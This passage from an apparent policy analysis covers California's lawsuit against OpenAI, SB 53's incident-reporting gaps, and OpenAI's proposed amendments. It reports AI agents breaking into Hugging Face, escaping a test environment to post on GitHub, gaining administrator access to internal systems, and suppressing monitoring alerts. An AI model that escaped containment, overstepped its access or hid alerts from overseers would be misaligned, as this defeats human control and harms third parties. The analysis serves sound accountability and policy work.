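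The title page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law. A later passage, quoted in Lansing's *Frontier AI Wants Autonomy. California Wants Accountability* (2026), likewise refers to consumer protection law and public nuisance. Because the Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful business practices in general, the state could still use a breach of SB 53 to support its case.

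Some of the complaint's allegations, that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies and misled the public about its safeguards, are close to what SB 53 prohibits. Bonta probably had practical reasons for suing under older laws. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up profits from the risky ones. But SB 53 provides only for a civil penalty. OpenAI's legal framework also applies mainly to models it has released, and these models were being tested inside the company.

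Bonta also alleges in the complaint that OpenAI obstructed his investigation. He says it responded to subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI did admit to his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If the state needed subpoenas to learn this, the Attorney General had not received the information through SB 53's reporting requirements.

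OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major laboratory has identified. He said the company had engaged constructively with Bonta's office and, since the attack, had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

A public failure seems to have changed OpenAI's practices more than the duty to publish a framework did. Pusateri's reply for OpenAI dates the new safeguards from the attack, and Constantin reports that OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules because of the breakouts. SB 53 had been in force for more than six months by then. The duty did give critics a text to compare with OpenAI's practices.

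Much less is public elsewhere. California's Office of Emergency Services receives the incident reports, but SB 53 does not require its first anonymised yearly summary until 1 January 2027. The EU AI Office has had enforcement powers since August 2026, but it is unclear how it has used them. It can question a company and request documents without announcing it, so the absence of news would not mean that it has been inactive.

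### Which companies attract complaints

Critics find more broken promises at companies that make more checkable promises. If one company publishes 40 precise commitments and another publishes 5, and each breaks a tenth of them, outsiders could find four breaches at the first and an average of half a breach at the second. OpenAI's detailed system cards made both complaints against it possible. xAI gave the Midas Project its best evidence by publishing a number, while outsiders can test almost nothing in NVIDIA's scoring formula.

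Some companies also get more scrutiny than others. Most of these cases come from one small watchdog group, and Gallagher's account covers Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI but not Meta, Microsoft, Amazon or NVIDIA. Bonta told a conference in September that his office was "looking very closely" at two early adopters, OpenAI and Anthropic (Cheng, 2026, *Rob Bonta*).

A lack of disclosed incidents is poor evidence of good conduct. Soon after the Hugging Face attack, KQED pointed out that Meta, Google DeepMind and xAI had disclosed no similar incidents. It warned that this didn't mean none had happened, and Meta disclosed one within days.

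### OpenAI's request for a stronger law

SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the attack on Hugging Face because the attack fell outside the act's narrow definition of a critical safety incident. KQED reported that the act also excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. Senator Wiener told KQED that he still considers the law strong but that the work isn't finished.

On 21 August OpenAI asked California to amend the act, which it had once opposed. Constantin describes it as the first major laboratory to do so. The company made three proposals:

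- The law should cover frontier models during training and evaluation, as well as after release.
- Developers should have to monitor those models for potential serious incidents.
- Developers should strengthen cybersecurity throughout development, so that a model can't get around their internal controls.

Fortune (2026) notes that OpenAI wanted the rules to go beyond reporting. But OpenAI proposed defining a serious incident narrowly, as conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information. The table applies that definition to incidents at OpenAI in 2026. Apart from the first entry on Hugging Face, the answers are inferences from the definition's wording.

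| Incident | Reportable under SB 53 now? | Within OpenAI's definition? |
|---|---|---|
| Models broke into Hugging Face | No | Yes |
| A model escaped its test environment and posted on GitHub, a site for sharing code | Probably not | Probably not, unless it also got past GitHub's security |
| Agents gained administrator access to OpenAI's own systems | Probably not | No, because no third party was involved |
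| Agents suppressed monitoring alerts inside OpenAI | Only if this happened outside a test designed to provoke it and materially raised catastrophic risk | No |

The third proposal would address the last two incidents by requiring better prevention, but the state might still not hear about them. The Carnegie Endowment argues in *Trust but Verify* that California must ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents. OpenAI's definition would only partly meet that need.

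OpenAI has already had to improve its monitoring, so the amendments would probably cost it less than they would cost rivals that have not. This gives it a commercial reason to request them, though the proposals may still be sound. If the legislature adopts them, the late adopters would have to change the most. Microsoft's and Amazon's frameworks have no procedure for risks from internal use, and xAI removed its explicit review in June. Any of these companies that trains a model above the compute threshold would need staff and software to monitor it from the start of training, months before it could be released.
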